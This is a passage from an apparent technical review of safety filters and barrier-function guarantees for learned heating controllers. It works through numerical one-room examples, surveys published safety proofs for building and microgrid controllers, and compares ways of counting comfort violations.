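Suppose someone opens a window, and the room loses an extra 1 kW that the model leaves out. This costs 0.125 K per step. The filter makes the predicted margin at least (1 − gamma) × h, but the real margin ends up 0.125 K lower:

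next h ≥ (1 − gamma) × h − 0.125

The two sides are equal at h = −0.125/gamma. If the margin h is at or above that value now, it will still be after the next step, because −(1 − gamma) × 0.125/gamma − 0.125 equals −0.125/gamma. The room can therefore fall to 19.875 °C with gamma = 1, 19.75 °C with gamma = 0.5 and 18.75 °C with gamma = 0.1.

The shortfall stops growing because the filter measures the real temperature at each step and raises the heating. At 19.75 °C, with gamma = 0.5 and 0 °C outdoors, it requires 4.95 kW of heating, which covers the 3.95 kW heat loss in the model and the 1 kW lost through the window.

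*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general form of this bound. If the error per step is at most e, the set of states with h ≥ −L × e/gamma is forward invariant. Here L is the most that h can change per unit change in the state, which is 1 for the room. The theorem concerns controllers designed on a simplified model of a larger system, and a one-room equation is such a model of air, walls and furniture.

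The bound describes the worst case, in which the error never ends. If the window is open for only two hours and the room starts at 20 °C, the lower bound at the end of that time is 0.71 K under the limit with gamma = 0.1, rather than 1.25 K. With gamma = 0.5, the shortfall after two hours is already within 0.001 K of the full 0.25 K. Worst-case constants can also make a bound too loose. For a related bound, on how closely a controller holds a simulated cart and pole at its target, Lutkus and colleagues obtained 3.13 from the formula and 1.93 from direct calculation along simulated runs.

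Control theorists call this kind of guarantee input-to-state safety. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) describes it as the state staying close to the safe set when disturbances are small. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) defines it using a set that equals the original safe set when there is no disturbance and expands as the largest disturbance grows. The room may therefore fall below its temperature limit, but only by a known amount, and an unmodelled heat loss of 0.5 kW lowers the guaranteed minimum temperature half as far as one of 1 kW.

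To make the limit itself hold, the filter must ask for more than it needs. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, add the largest possible error to the condition:

predicted next h ≥ (1 − gamma) × h + 0.125

The window then removes at most 0.125 K, and the real margin is still at least (1 − gamma) × h. In the room, this adds 1 kW to the minimum heating, so at 20.5 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors, with gamma = 0.5, the filter requires 3.1 kW instead of 2.1 kW. Raising the limit inside the filter from 20 °C to 20 + 0.125/gamma °C gives the same commands and is often easier to do in existing software.

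The tightened condition increases energy use even when the window is shut. If the policy never proposes heating, the room settles at 20.25 °C with gamma = 0.5 and loses an extra 1.2 kWh of heat a day. With gamma = 0.1, it settles at 21.25 °C and loses an extra 6 kWh a day. The heater must also keep 1 kW in reserve, so it can guarantee 20 °C only down to −5 °C outdoors instead of −10 °C. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) states more generally that a worst-case design needs more conservative control than one with access to the true model.

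A predictive filter needs a larger allowance for steps further ahead, because errors add up along the plan. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 example, a pendulum may not swing past 185 degrees. Their formula and settings reduce this limit to about 181 degrees one step ahead and 118 degrees nineteen steps ahead. For the room, a plan that allows for the open window throughout the four-hour cold spell must start at 23.5 °C instead of 21.0 °C, because the window takes up 1 kW of the heater's 6 kW.

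All of these repairs need a figure for the largest error. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe verification methods from power systems that prove a maximum error for a learned model, relative to the equations it approximates. Such a proof does not cover heat loss through the window, because the equations don't include a window. An engineer has to estimate that loss from the building's records or the size of the window. If the estimate is 1 kW and the true loss is 2 kW, the extra kilowatt can still push the room 0.125/gamma below its limit.

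### What happens between two decisions

The discrete-time condition applies only when the controller acts. That is enough for the room's temperature, but electrical power can jump at any moment. Suppose appliances draw 3 kW, the grid connection allows 5 kW, and the filter gives the remaining 2 kW to the heater. A minute later, someone switches on a 2 kW oven. The connection then carries 7 kW until the next decision, up to 14 minutes later. A fast device that cuts the heater within seconds is a better solution than having the filter always keep 2 kW free for the oven, which would leave nothing for heating.

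A filter that uses the continuous-time condition needs an explicit allowance for the time between samples. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) subtract a margin from the rate at which the system may approach its limit. The margin covers how far conditions can change before the next sample, so a longer interval needs a larger margin.

The power the filter requires depends heavily on how an engineer calculates this margin. Suppose the room is at 20.5 °C with 0 °C outdoors, 15-minute steps and an allowed approach rate of 4 × h per hour. One formula from Breeden and colleagues multiplies the step length by the fastest possible temperature change and by a sensitivity constant. With this formula, the filter requires 5 kW. Another of their formulas starts from the discrete-time condition and adds a bound on how sharply the temperature curve can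 bend. With that one, the filter requires 0.125 kW, close to the 0.1 kW of the one-step filter. Breeden and colleagues prove that the second formula's margin is never more than half the first's. It is far smaller here because the room's temperature curve is nearly straight over 15 minutes.

Some work instead accepts a small overshoot of the safety limit. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a slightly enlarged safe set stays invariant if the error from holding an action constant is small enough, which frequent sampling ensures. Faster sampling does not always remove the need for a margin, though. In an example in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023), where the margin also covers outside disturbances, sampling ten times as often reduced the margin by only about 8%.

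### Heat that arrives late

So far the heater has warmed the room directly. Floor heating warms a concrete slab, and the slab warms the room. Give the slab a heat capacity of 5 kWh/K and let it pass 1 kW to the room for each kelvin of difference between them. With F for the slab temperature, the model becomes:

next T = T + 0.125 × ((T_out − T)/5 + F − T)

next F = F + 0.05 × (P − (F − T))

The heating power P no longer appears in the equation for the next room temperature, so the filter cannot influence the basic barrier condition. Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors, the room is at 20.2 °C and the slab has cooled to 22 °C. The room receives 1.8 kW from the slab and loses 4.04 kW, so it will be at 19.92 °C in a quarter of an hour, whatever power the filter commands. Even at full power from this point on, the room cools for two hours and reaches 19.28 °C before it starts to warm.

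A higher-order barrier function applies the barrier idea twice. The first condition, on the room temperature, becomes a requirement on the slab:

F ≥ T + (T − T_out)/5 − 8 × gamma × (T − 20)

With gamma = 0.5 and the room at 20.2 °C, the slab must be at least 23.44 °C. The filter then treats the gap between F and this minimum as a second margin. P does affect this margin, and the filter keeps it non-negative too.

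The guarantee can also fail because the heater's power is limited. If the room is at 20.2 °C and the slab is exactly at its 23.44 °C minimum, the room cools to 20.1 °C in the next step and the slab's minimum rises to 23.72 °C. Warming the slab that fast takes 8.84 kW, more than the heater can supply. With gamma = 0.1, the slab's minimum at the same room temperature is 24.08 °C, and keeping to it takes only 3.72 kW. The smaller gamma makes the filter act earlier, which gives slow equipment the time it needs.

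Engineers can check for this problem before installing the filter. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives tests for linear systems with higher-order barriers and actuator limits, a class that includes simple thermal models like this one. Some of the tests are linear programs, which engineers can use to choose the decay rates. A backup controller does not need the second barrier, because its simulated run includes the slab. From 20.2 °C and a 22 °C slab, the run would dip to 19.28 °C, so the filter would not have let the slab cool that far.

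A fixed delay, such as the time hot water takes to travel through a long pipe, needs a different correction. The filter can use the commands it has already sent to predict the state when a new command takes effect, and apply the barrier condition to that predicted state. Singletary and colleagues show how to handle a known delay while keeping the constraint linear in the action, so the filter still solves a QP. They tested the method on a simulated Segway. Designing for a known delay restricts the controller much less than designing for any delay within a range.

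### Limits that conflict

A filter may be able to meet each limit separately but not all of them at once. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls barrier functions compatible when one action can satisfy all of them, and proposes a way to design compatible barriers for upper and lower limits on a system's outputs. Merging several barriers into one function does not solve the problem in general. Mestres and colleagues note that the merged function may shrink the safe set and that the QP may still have no solution.

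On a winter evening at 0 °C, for example, the room might be at 20.5 °C, with appliances drawing 4 kW of the 5 kW connection and the battery holding 1.2 kWh, just above its 1 kWh minimum. With gamma = 0.5, the battery barrier limits discharge to 0.4 kW, so at most 1.4 kW is available for heating. The comfort barrier requires 2.1 kW, so the QP has no solution.

This conflict comes partly from gamma. With gamma = 1, the comfort barrier requires only 0.1 kW, and the problem has a solution again. But if the appliances stay on, the room soon reaches 20 °C and needs about 4 kW to stay there, and then no choice of gamma removes the conflict.

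The lasting fix is to prepare for the conflict in advance. If the appliances run at 4 kW for two hours, the room is short by 3 kW over that time, or 6 kWh. The battery can supply that if it starts with at least 7 kWh. Alternatively, the room can start at 23.4 °C and cool to 20 °C on the remaining 1 kW. A safe set for this house therefore has to combine the room temperature, the battery charge and the expected appliance load. A predictive filter finds such combinations by planning ahead.

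Many designers choose in advance which limit the filter protects. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, simulated a heated apartment that must keep its energy use below a set amount when the grid operator asks. Their filter, which isn't based on barrier functions, guarantees that the apartment meets every request, but comfort appears only in the reward. Temperature violations rose slightly compared with the same kind of controller without a filter.

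### Slack variables and fallback actions

When no action meets every limit, the filter must still send something to the equipment. One option is a slack variable, an amount by which the filter may break a condition at a price. The comfort condition becomes:

next h ≥ (1 − gamma) × h − s, with s ≥ 0

The filter then minimises the change to the policy's action plus a penalty on s. In the evening example it sends all 1.4 kW to the heater and sets s to 0.0875 K. Using slack means that the invariance proof no longer applies, though it does not always mean a violation. Here the room ends the step at 20.16 °C, still inside the band, but falls to 19.81 °C one step later.

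Designers usually allow slack in the comfort limits and keep the power cap and battery limits strict, since a slightly cool room does less harm than an overload. It must still be possible to satisfy the strict limits together. If the appliances alone drew 6 kW, above the cap, and the battery were empty, the controller could not meet both strict limits even if it relaxed comfort.

The form of the penalty on the slack s also matters. For example, if the room is at 20.5 °C with 0 °C outdoors, gamma is 0.5 and the controller proposes no heating, the filter must send 2.1 kW to meet the constraint without slack. With a penalty of 100 × s², it sends only 1.3 kW even when the full 6 kW is available, because a little slack adds less to the objective than a larger correction would. With a penalty proportional to s and a weight above 33.6, it sends the full 2.1 kW.

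Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) avoid this tuning by solving two problems in sequence. The first finds the smallest slack that makes the problem feasible, regardless of what the policy proposes. The second keeps that slack fixed and finds the feasible action closest to the proposed one. Whenever the strict problem has a solution, the result is the same as without slack.

Ordinary slack keeps the filter feasible, but Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that it is unclear whether the state ever returns to the region where the strict filter works. Their predictive barrier function addresses this by tightening the limits along the plan and applying a control barrier function to the last planned state, so that the total slack shrinks from one step to the next until it reaches zero. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) restates the result and replaces the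 slack calculation with a neural network to save computing time.

This guarantee is of recovery after a violation rather than of no violations, and it also holds only if the equipment can achieve that recovery. If a cold spell leaves the room at 19.5 °C, the heater can return it to the safe range only once the outdoor temperature is above −10 °C.

The other option is to apply a fixed fallback action when the filter finds no solution. Its value depends on whether someone has proved that it works from the current state. Such a proof exists for continuing an earlier plan, if the model is right. One also exists for the backup action of Singletary and colleagues, which keeps the system safe when their cautious condition has no solution at a safe state. Full heating is the best available response in a room that is already too cold, but it does not guarantee when the temperature will be back within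 the limit. A conventional thermostat does not guarantee this either, unless someone has analysed it with the building's limits.

Because slack and fallback actions let the filter always produce a command, a building could run for weeks outside the conditions of its guarantee without the operator knowing. The software should therefore record each use of slack and each fallback action, along with its size.

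### Sensors and unmeasured states

The filter calculates the margin from measurements, so a sensor error makes the margin wrong. If the sensor reads 0.3 K too high, the filter keeps the reading at 20 °C while the room is near 19.7 °C. For all the gamma values used here, an error of this size can put the room at most 0.3 K below its limit, whereas the effect of an unmodelled heat loss grows as gamma shrinks. Raising the limit in the filter to 20.3 °C fully corrects for the sensor error, provided the error never exceeds 0.3 K.

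For more complex systems, Singletary and colleagues apply the barrier condition to every state consistent with the measurement, so that the action is safe for all of them. To keep the calculation manageable, they require that the states of two copies of the system under the same commands never move further apart. The room has this property because the warmer copy loses more heat, so the difference shrinks by 2.5% per step.

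Sensor placement can cause larger errors than the sensor itself. A thermostat above a radiator or in direct sun can read well above the temperature where people sit, and its error changes during the day. An engineer who bases the safety margin on the manufacturer's accuracy figure will make it too small.

Some quantities the filter needs are not measured by any sensor. Few homes measure the temperature inside a floor slab, so the software must estimate it from past heating and room temperatures. In the floor-heating model, a 1 K error in that estimate changes the predicted heat flow by 1 kW. This is the same size as the effect of the open window, and the same tightened condition covers it. Occupancy is harder to handle because it determines which limit applies. If the family comes home two hours early to a room at 17 °C, the filter may have worked correctly but used the comfort band for an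 empty home.

### Guarantees and their conditions

The table gathers the guarantees for the lower comfort limit of 20 °C in the one-room model, with 15-minute steps.

| Filter | What it guarantees | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic barrier condition | At least 20 °C | Exact model and sensor; outdoors at −10 °C or warmer |
| Basic condition with an unmodelled loss of up to 1 kW | At least 20 − 0.125/gamma °C | Heater can also cover the extra loss |
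| Condition tightened by 0.125 K | At least 20 °C | Unmodelled loss of at most 1 kW; outdoors at −5 °C or warmer |
| Predictive filter or backup controller | At least 20 °C, including through cold spells | A safe plan or backup run exists at the start; forecast and model right, or errors within the allowance |
| Higher-order barrier for floor heating | At least 20 °C | Slab warm enough at the start; gamma small enough for the heater; slab temperature known |
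| Basic condition with a sensor error of up to 0.3 K | At least 19.7 °C | Exact model otherwise |
| Slack on comfort | Power cap and battery limits hold; comfort only while slack is zero | Strict limits compatible with each other |
| Predictive barrier function with slack | Return to the safe set after a violation | Accurate model and enough heating power during recovery |

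## Safety proofs worked out on models of buildings and energy systems

The one-room guarantees can be proved in a few lines of algebra. Researchers have also computed guarantees for models with up to 1,000 rooms, for a small power network, and for trained policies that control eight zones at once. A figure such as "95% safe" is hard to interpret without knowing which model and time period it covers.

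### Absolute, probabilistic and finite-horizon guarantees

Forward invariance is an absolute guarantee that rules out violations at all times, as long as the model's assumptions hold. It requires a known limit on the size of disturbances, such as the 1 kW window loss in the one-room model.

A probabilistic guarantee gives a minimum probability that the system stays safe. Researchers use it when they model disturbances as random noise, often with a normal distribution, which has no largest value. Suppose a controller aims for 20.25 °C at every 15-minute step, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 K shifts the result. The chance of ending a given step below 20 °C is 0.6%. The chance that this happens at least once is 45% over a day and over 98% over a week.

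Aiming higher lowers these figures but never to zero, so with such noise every room eventually leaves its band. A probabilistic guarantee therefore usually covers a stated number of steps, called a finite horizon. It also matters whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole period, since the same controller has a 0.6% chance of leaving the band at each step and a 45% chance over the period.

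### Bounding the chance that rooms leave their band

For random systems, a barrier certificate works as a risk score B. Unlike the margin h, it is low in safe states. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and is at most η at the start. From any safe state, its expected value rises by at most β per step. After N steps the expected score is therefore at most η + βN. Because every unsafe state scores at least 1, the chance of reaching one cannot exceed the expected score:

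probability of staying safe for N steps ≥ 1 − (η + βN)

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) applied this idea to ten connected, unheated rooms in surroundings at 20 °C. Each time step lasts five minutes, and the noise in each room has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C per step. A solver searched for the score among quadratic polynomials and proved each condition by writing an expression as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the effort grows polynomially with the number of rooms, whereas it grows exponentially for methods that divide the temperatures into a grid.

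The search took 18 minutes and gave a safety probability of at least 0.982. Simulations with 50,000 runs put the true value between 0.9984 and 0.9997, so the certificate allows at least 11 times as many failures as actually occur. If all ten rooms start between 18 and 19.75 °C, a failure occurs only when all ten are between 20.25 and 22 °C at the same moment. A second certificate covers the reverse case. A single room at 25 °C would not count as a failure, so the probability is a poor measure of comfort. Jagtap and colleagues state a horizon of 50 steps, but the calculation they list uses 9, or 45 minutes.

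*Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (Nejati, Soudjani and Zamani, 2020) covers a building of 1,000 rooms by calculating a score for only one. The rooms form a ring, each exchanging heat with two neighbours. It is −1 °C outdoors, and each heater has seven settings. The paper treats the neighbours' temperatures as an outside influence on the room, then takes the largest of the 1,000 room scores as the building's score. A "small-gain" condition, which limits how strongly rooms can affect one another, is meant to justify this step. If every room starts between 19 and 21 °C, the paper gives a probability of at least 0.87 that all of them stay between 17 and 23 °C for ten steps.

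Nearly all of the 13% allowance comes from the starting score, which can be 0.16 when unsafe states score 1.2. Each further step adds only about 0.05 percentage points. The result also needs caution because the building has the same constants as a single room, so the formula would give 87% for ten rooms or a million. That cannot be right if each room has independent, normally distributed noise, because with enough rooms at least one is almost certain to leave the band in the first step. Nejati and colleagues plot ten simulated runs of one representative room, which does not test the claim for the whole ring.

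Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, calculated the certificate and the controller together. They divided the possible temperatures of three rooms into 900 regions and gave each region one score and one heater setting per room. They found the best combination of scores and settings with a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves exactly. The program had about 2.4 million variables and took 497 seconds.

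The rooms must stay between 17 and 21 °C for 50 steps, with −1 °C outdoors and noise of 0.1 °C per step. One room starts between 18.5 and 19.5 °C and the other two between 18.5 and 19 °C. The solution has η = 0.0429 and β = 0.00023, so the probability that the rooms stay in the band is at least 1 − (η + 50β) = 0.946. Mazouz and colleagues report this as 0.95, the threshold they had set. A coarser division into 500 regions took 301 seconds and gave 0.94. In 500 simulated runs of 100 steps, no room left the band.

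If each step lasts 15 minutes, 50 steps cover about half a day. The 0.95 bound would then allow violations in an average of nine out of 180 such periods, provided each period begins inside the starting range. The bound weakens with time, and this certificate gives no guarantee beyond about 4,200 steps, or six weeks.

The controller is not learned, and the optimisation covers safety but not energy use. The method is also hard to extend to more rooms, because dividing the temperatures of ten rooms as finely as those of three would take about seven billion regions.

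### An absolute limit for four rooms

He and colleagues applied their backup-controller formula from the previous section to four rooms in a row, where only the two end rooms have heaters. The controller tries to bring the middle rooms to 20 °C, which requires overheating the end rooms, and the filter must keep the end rooms at or below 26 °C. The guarantee holds with certainty and indefinitely because the model has no noise and the outdoor temperature is always 0 °C.

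This model is difficult because heat transfer doubles when a heater is more than 5 °C warmer or cooler than its room. The effect of a command depends on which mode it triggers, so the filter has to solve a QP that also contains yes-or-no choices. He and colleagues derived an explicit formula that approximates the solution and still meets the safety conditions. It cut computing time by a factor of 10 to 100 but made temperature tracking slightly worse.

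Predicting four seconds ahead made the filter less conservative. The end rooms came within 0.16 °C of their limit, instead of staying at least 1.46 °C below it, and the middle rooms got closer to 20 °C.

The proof covers only overheating. The middle rooms have a target but no lower limit, so the filter would let them get cold. A hand-designed controller proposes the actions, although the filter would work the same way with a learned one.

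### Handing control to a proven baseline

A trained controller can also have a safety guarantee without any proof about its neural network. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a microgrid, a local electricity network with its own generators and loads. A neural network trained by RL controls the voltage of a solar panel's inverter, which converts the panel's output to alternating current. The baseline controller is a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to power. A barrier certificate proves that the baseline controller keeps the voltage within its limits from any state where the certificate is positive.

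At each control period, a decision module predicts the certificate's value one period ahead under the network's proposed action and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. The baseline takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the state could leave the range for which the error bound holds. The network regains control once the margin is large enough to last several more periods at its current rate of change. Damare and colleagues state that this heuristic return rule does not affect safety, but their decision module runs the takeover test only while the network is already in control, so the network's first action after a return goes unchecked. Running the test on that action as well would fix this.

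In the one-room model, a thermostat could serve as the baseline if someone had proved that it keeps the room safe. At 20.5 °C with 0 °C outdoors, the room would fall to 19.99 °C if the learned controller proposed no heating, so the thermostat would take over and might heat at the full 6 kW. A barrier filter with gamma = 1 would apply 0.1 kW. Switching is therefore a blunter correction, but it needs no optimiser on site, and the engineer only has to analyse the simpler controller.

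The guarantee holds with certainty and for all time if the system starts in a state from which the baseline can keep it safe and the takeover test covers every action the neural controller takes. The guarantee also depends on the equations for the inverters and the electrical network. Damare and colleagues do not model the loads explicitly and represent changes in demand by varying the power setpoints. They tested the design in a detailed real-time power simulator with up to three energy sources, and the system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural controller.

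### Checking a policy's commands

Other researchers prove properties of the trained policy itself, which is easier if the policy has a simple form. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) replaces a learned heating and cooling controller with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about temperature, weather and occupancy that ends in a thermostat setpoint. The original controller used a random search to find a good setpoint, so under identical conditions on one simulated winter day, it had more than a 10% chance of choosing the lowest heating setpoint, 15 °C, and more than a 10% chance of choosing the highest, 22 °C.

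An and colleagues ran the original controller repeatedly on each situation and trained the tree on the controller's most frequent choice. They sampled situations close to the building's historical records because each decision took about half a second to calculate, and covering even a coarse grid of situations would have taken 444 hours.

Two of the requirements are absolute. The setpoint must be above the zone temperature when the zone is too cold and below it when the zone is too warm. The decision tree has a finite number of leaves, so an algorithm can check them all and correct those that fail. These requirements apply only to the setpoint, so a room can still stay cold if its heater is too weak. The third requirement is that a zone inside the comfort band must stay there with a probability above a threshold that the building manager chooses. This probability is estimated with a thermal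 model learned from past data. The tree used 1,127 times less computation than the controller it replaced.

### A probability for the next 15 minutes

*End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) certifies neural policies for a simulated block of four flats in Spain. Each flat has two zones and one thermostat, and every zone must stay between 19 and 24 °C. The training method simulates the next hour or two with a learned building model, calculates the electricity bill and any violations, and adjusts the policy and the model together to reduce the bill and the violations.

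The guarantee allows for errors in that model. Xu and colleagues compared its predictions with held-out temperature data and set a margin that covers about 99% of the errors. For one step ahead, the margin averaged 1.15 °C, which narrows the band to about 20.2 to 22.9 °C. On a separate sample, they measured the fraction of cases in which the policy's first action put the predicted temperatures of all eight zones inside the narrower band. They then subtracted from this fraction an allowance for the limited sample size and 0.01 for the chance that the model error exceeds its margin.

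Across 80 training settings, the median guaranteed probability was 0.814 and the best was 0.864, with 99% confidence. For policies trained on a fixed model, the median was zero, mainly because the larger margin of 1.67 °C left a much narrower temperature band that all eight zones had to meet at once.

The guarantee covers one 15-minute step. A policy with a bound of 0.814 may fail in up to 18.6% of steps. Over six steps, the allowed failure probabilities add up to more than 1, so the certificate gives no guarantee about staying in the band for an hour and a half. The probability is also an average over situations, so failures could be concentrated on the coldest mornings.

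The proof assumes that future situations resemble those in the calibration data. Xu and colleagues measured the model's errors under recorded thermostat settings, but the trained policy sets its own, which may take the building into conditions where the model is less accurate.

The policies did better in simulation than the certificate requires. In the coldest week of the weather file, a policy trained without margins accumulated 277 Kelvin-hours of violations. A policy trained with margins had none, but its electricity bill was 25% higher. Each policy decision took 0.4 milliseconds. MPC with the same type of margins had 0.09 Kelvin-hours of violations and took 12 seconds per decision on average, but its bill rose by only 3%.

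The margins grow with the length of the prediction, as they do in a predictive filter. Once a margin reaches 2.5 °C, no temperature in a 5 °C band satisfies both limits. When the policies planned two hours ahead instead of one, the number of settings with a usable band at every step fell from 76 of 80 to 4.

### Covering a year of recorded situations

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) aimed for an absolute safety guarantee for a neural policy. They simulated eight zones in Morocco with a shared heat pump system and a comfort band of 20 to 26 °C. The policy reads 84 measurements every ten minutes and sets 16 thermostat values.

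Their argument uses Lipschitz constants, each of which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the difference between two inputs. Suppose a recorded situation led to 23 °C in every zone ten minutes later. If the Lipschitz constants of the policy and the building are known, a slightly different situation must also lead to temperatures near 23 °C. When every possible situation is close to a recorded one, the recorded outcomes put limits on what can happen in all of them.

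The possible difference between a situation and its nearest record is the safety buffer r. It adds up four effects:

| Source of the difference | Contribution to r |
|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 0.372 °C |
| Other measurements, such as weather and occupancy | 0.277 °C |
| The policy's response | 0.332 °C |
| Disturbances | 0.016 °C |
| Total | 0.997 °C |

If every recorded next temperature lies at least r inside the 20–26 °C band, between about 21 and 25 °C, then every possible next temperature lies within the band, and the band is forward invariant. Ziadi and colleagues report a safety margin of 2.003 °C. This is half the width of the band minus r, so it does not mean that the rooms stay 2 °C away from their limits.

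The argument can work only if the policy keeps well away from the limits. Ziadi and colleagues' main policy had at least one zone outside the band in 15.4% of time steps, so it could not be certified. They retrained it with 99% of the reward weight on comfort and 1% on energy. They report that a greater weight on energy moves the policy closer to the edges of the band and increases both its Lipschitz constant and the distances between records. Their reported 2.4% energy saving comes from the main policy, not the retrained one that was certified.

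The published evidence does not complete the proof, because Ziadi and colleagues show only that all zones stayed between 20 and 26 °C over the simulated year, and the theorem requires the narrower range of 21 to 25 °C. The method is also inconsistent, because the theorem covers a room at 20.3 °C, but if all recorded temperatures lie between 21 and 25 °C, no record is close to such a room. Ziadi and colleagues measured the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour, which gives no information about situations the building never reached.

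The constants for the building are estimates too, because the EnergyPlus simulator does not provide them directly. Each is the largest magnification found in the data, so the true value could be higher. The estimate for zone temperature is 34.6, which would let a 1 °C difference grow to 34.6 °C in ten minutes, compared with a factor of 0.975 per step in the one-room model. The result is best treated as a check of the policy near situations it has already encountered, with the same weather and fixed occupancy schedule.

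### Scale, conservatism and assumptions

| Study | Model | Guarantee | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagtap and colleagues | Ten rooms, no heaters | Probability at least 0.982; 50 steps stated, 9 calculated | 18 minutes, once |
| Nejati and colleagues | Ring of 1,000 rooms | Probability at least 0.87 over 10 steps, if the combination step is valid | None given for the rooms |
| Mazouz and colleagues | Three heated rooms | Probability about 0.95 over 50 steps | 497 seconds, once |
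| He and colleagues | Four rooms, two heated | Absolute, upper limit only | An optimisation at every step, or a formula 10 to 100 times faster |
| Damare and colleagues | Microgrid, up to three sources | Absolute for voltage limits, given a test of every network action | A short calculation at every step |
| An and colleagues | One controlled zone | Absolute for the direction of the setpoint; probabilistic for temperature | 0.5 seconds per training example |
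| Xu and colleagues | Eight zones, detailed simulator | Median probability at least 0.814 for one step | 0.4 milliseconds per decision |
| Ziadi and colleagues | Eight zones, detailed simulator | Absolute in intention, with gaps in the proof | One calculation after training; no time given |

The proofs with the fewest gaps use the simplest equations, and some of those equations describe unusual buildings. In the four-room model, a room without heating or neighbours would lose most of its warmth to the outdoors in about 17 minutes, compared with ten hours in the one-room model. In the three-room model, 90% of a room's next temperature comes from its neighbours. The two central rooms of the ten-room model keep almost none of their own heat from one five-minute step to the next. A certificate for such rooms does not apply to a real building, although an engineer could repeat the calculation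 with measured values.

The detailed simulators used in the eight-zone studies behave more like real buildings, but they provide no equations simple enough for a direct proof. Researchers therefore have to infer the building's behaviour from data, and the guarantee depends on future conditions resembling those in the data. A new tenant, a blocked radiator or an unusually cold winter could invalidate the guarantee.

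Damare and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their proof concerns only the baseline, so retraining the neural network does not affect it. This is a considerable advantage for a building with a simple thermostat and a learned policy that changes every few months. The engineer still has to prove that the thermostat can keep the rooms within their limits.

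## How violations are counted

A safety proof bounds how often a model of a building can leave its comfort band, while in experiments researchers count how often a building, or a detailed simulation of one, leaves it. They count these violations in several ways, and two correct counts of the same day can rank two controllers in opposite orders.

In a hypothetical example, a room has a setpoint of 21 °C and a comfort band of 20 to 22 °C, and people use it for ten hours of the day. Controller A lets the room sit at 19.8 °C for five of those hours, and controller B lets it fall to 17.5 °C for one. Both controllers keep the room at 21 °C for the rest of the 24 hours.

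### Violation rate, Kelvin-hours and worst excursion

The basic quantity is the excursion v, the distance from the room temperature T to the nearest edge of the band. With L and U for the lower and upper limits:

v = max(0, L − T, T − U)

The excursion is zero inside the band. Controller A has an excursion of 0.2 K for five hours, and controller B has one of 2.5 K for one hour. The violation rate counts how often the excursion is above zero:

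violation rate = (steps with v > 0) / (steps counted)

Over the ten occupied hours, the violation rate is 50% for A and 10% for B. Over all 24 hours, the same violations give rates of 21% and 4%. For an office in use 50 hours a week, dividing by every hour of the week makes the rate less than a third of the occupied-hours figure. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which tests a language model as the controller of five zones, divides by occupied samples only, while the formula that Nweye and colleagues give for CityLearn divides by all time steps.

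A rate ignores the size of a violation. Kelvin-hours include it, by multiplying each excursion by the length of the step, Δt, and adding up the results:

Kelvin-hours = Δt × (sum of v over all steps)

Controller A has 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 kelvin-hours and B has 2.5 × 1 = 2.5, so B is now the worse controller. The sum is the same for a tenth of a degree over ten hours as for a full degree over one hour, although few occupants would notice a tenth of a degree. The worst excursion, the largest v in the period, distinguishes these cases. It is 0.2 K for A and 2.5 K for B.

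*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes instantaneous limits, which must hold at every step, from cumulative limits, which keep a sum or an average within a budget. The worst excursion tests an instantaneous limit, while the rate and the Kelvin-hours test cumulative ones. With a budget of 2 Kelvin-hours a day, controller A meets the constraint even though it spends half the occupied day outside the band. A study that reports a constraint as satisfied therefore needs to give the budget.

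The measure of violations a policy learns to limit can also differ from the one reported in the results. Liebeskind and colleagues trained some of their policies against a discounted sum of excursions, in which each 15-minute step counts for 1% less than the one before, so a violation a day ahead counts for 38% as much as an immediate one. They report undiscounted Kelvin-hours, which are easier to compare with other work.

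### Distance from the setpoint

Some studies have no fixed comfort band and measure the distance from the thermostat setpoint instead. A step is a violation if

|T − setpoint| > tolerance

With a tolerance of 2 °C, the room temperature may range from 19 to 23 °C. Controller A always keeps the room within this range, and B lets it leave the range for one hour, or 10% of the occupied day.

Changing the tolerance can reverse the ranking of two controllers as well as change their scores. Aswani, Master and colleagues allowed 1 °F (0.56 °C) when they scored comfort in a large university building in Berkeley (*Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC*, 2012). With that tolerance, violations on the invented day total 3.2 Kelvin-hours for A and 2.9 for B, so A is now slightly worse. Raising the lower limit by a tenth of a degree adds 0.5 Kelvin-hours to A's score, because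 A is cold for five hours, but only 0.1 to B's. The two controllers score the same when the lower limit is about 20.4 °C.

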